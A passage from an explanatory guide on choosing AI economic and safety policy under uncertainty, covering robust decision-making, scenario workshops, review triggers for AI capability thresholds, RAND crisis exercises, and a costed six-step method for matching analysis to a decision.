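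Critics object that the choice of which cases to test brings probabilities back in. If the analyst tests job losses spread evenly between 1,000 and 8,000 a year, and 3,000 people always leave by choice, the plan works in about 57% of the runs. If she extends the range to 12,000, it works in 36%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. Analysts can also define robustness differently, for example as low regret or as meeting a minimum target in most runs, and these definitions may favour different plans. They can also find only the failures that the model's equations allow.

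Supporters of expected value have a more basic objection: anyone who pays to protect against a future is acting as if it had some probability, so they should state that probability and let others challenge it. Defenders of robust decision-making can reply that people who disagree about probabilities often agree about the conditions in which a plan would fail, and then have only the probability of those conditions left to discuss. This is a good reason to look first for ways a plan could fail. But the agency still has to decide how much to spend on private colleges, which requires at least a rough probability.

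### Actions for a slow future and a fast one

Few organisations have a suitable computer model, but a workshop can apply a simpler version of the same idea. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes the plan for the July 2026 Washington workshop, where participants worked backward from two futures. The workshop's partner was the Windfall Trust, which is concerned with sharing AI's economic gains. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI improves more and more slowly and mainly affects knowledge work. Insecure contracts and irregular incomes spread, but the unemployment rate does not rise enough to make governments respond. In the fast scenario, AI and robotics advance quickly, and jobs disappear before tax and welfare systems can adapt.

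The organisers brought draft recommendations on subjects such as taxation, public investment and worker power. They planned to ask participants to criticise these, add what was missing and identify "no-regrets" actions worth taking in either future. The Windfall Trust was to draw on the participants' views for a detailed report on the scenarios in autumn 2026, and Partnership on AI was to use them in recommendations by the end of the year.

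A strictly no-regrets action must be the best use of the money in every scenario, and such actions are rare. In the agency's example, even the cautious policy B has a regret of 6 if progress is slow. A more realistic test is whether an action's benefits exceed its costs in both futures.

Passing that test would be weaker evidence than it seems, because workers do badly in both scenarios, so a fund for people who lose income to AI would look sensible in either. Participants would learn more about the fund's risks from a third scenario in which AI raises demand for most workers and the fund's taxes slow hiring. The organisers could also compare the final recommendations with their draft to see how many came from participants.

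### Triggers for reconsidering a decision

A decision-maker who can change course later does not need one policy that suits every future. Suppose the agency thinks the economists' weights and the panel's weights are equally likely to be right. Policy A then has an expected value of 4.38 and policy B has one of 4.11. Learning which weights are right before it chooses a policy would add about 0.3 to the expected value, while learning which scenario is coming would add 2.2. In this example, the agency has more to gain from being able to change policy later than from better probabilities today.

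Sarma and colleagues propose that governments agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider their plans. One example is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Another is AI doing more than half of AI research. They suggest that different policies should respond to different kinds of evidence:

- **Security measures** should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, before companies release them.
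- **Support for research** should continue steadily, because training people and building laboratories takes years.
- **Help for workers** can respond to measured changes in jobs and pay, provided that the government has set up the necessary programmes beforehand.

The proviso about workers is essential, because the agency's new training places open two years after parliament approves the funding. A fall in adverts for junior office jobs would be a better trigger than a rise in redundancies if it usually comes first, even though it would cause more false alarms.

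The trigger also has to be observable. AI companies are in the best position to know how much of their research AI does, but they may not want to publish a figure that could lead to new rules. A government that adopts this trigger would need to arrange access for independent inspectors or use a second measure that outsiders can check.

Sarma and colleagues advise against making the policy response automatic. AI systems have passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, and no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. The meaning of a threshold can also change between when a government sets it and when AI reaches it. But officials can easily ignore a trigger that leads only to another discussion.

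A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic without deciding the policy in advance. For example, a rule could require the agency's board to meet within 30 days and publish its decision with reasons. Fully automatic responses can work when the statistic is well established and the policy is easy to reverse. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefit become available when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. Nobody has a comparably reliable statistic for dangerous AI capabilities.

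RAND's exercises on the day after artificial general intelligence can help test whether a government would know what to do once a trigger had been reached. They adapt a format RAND used in the 1990s for nuclear crises. Players act as senior officials in a future emergency, then return to the present and discuss what they should have prepared. The exercises can reveal that nobody has the authority to take a necessary step, though players may put too much weight on the crisis they have just played through.

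### Matching the methods to the decision

An organiser usually has a deadline and a budget before she has a method. She can work out what to do in six steps.

1. Write down the decision, the deadline, who will make it, and every serious option, including doing nothing.
2. Fill in a table of options and scenarios with rough guesses, which should take an afternoon. Change the guesses within reasonable limits and see whether the best option changes. If it does not, stop there and recommend that option.
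3. If it does change, find out which guess matters most and choose the method that can improve it.

| What the choice depends on | Method |
|---|---|
| **Whether there are better options** | A survey or workshop with people the decision affects |
| **How well a policy works** | Past programmes, a trial, or experts answering questions about effects |
| **How likely a scenario is** | Expert forecasts, compared with the probability at which the choice changes |
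| **Whose gains and losses matter most** | Discussion with participants, followed by a decision from elected officials |
| **A dispute that no evidence will settle in time** | A search for conditions in which the plan fails, with triggers for review |

4. Compare the cost of the method with what a better answer would be worth. For the agency, knowing which set of scenario probabilities was right would be worth about €300,000, and no survey could settle that completely. Barnett and colleagues paid their participants about $460 in total. The Forecasting Research Institute paid experts $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and its published rates and prizes imply total payments of between $105,000 and $194,000. The agency should therefore use the institute's published forecasts instead of commissioning a similar survey.
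5. Fit the work to the time available. The payments below are rough estimates and leave out staff, travel and rooms.

| Time | A suitable mix | Payments to participants |
|---|---|---|
| **One week** | Published forecasts, calls to ten people the decision affects, and a calculation of where the choice changes | Under $1,000 |
| **Three months** | A public survey to collect and rank options, twelve experts to estimate effects, and a day's workshop for 24 people to weigh them | About $14,000 |
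| **A year or more** | A standing panel, several workshops, a computer model and a set of triggers | Over $100,000 |

6. Publish the choice with the forecasts and values behind it, the triggers for reviewing it, and the name of the person who will check them. If the decision is hard to reverse, set a date for a review even if no trigger has been reached, because the agency may have chosen the wrong signs to watch.
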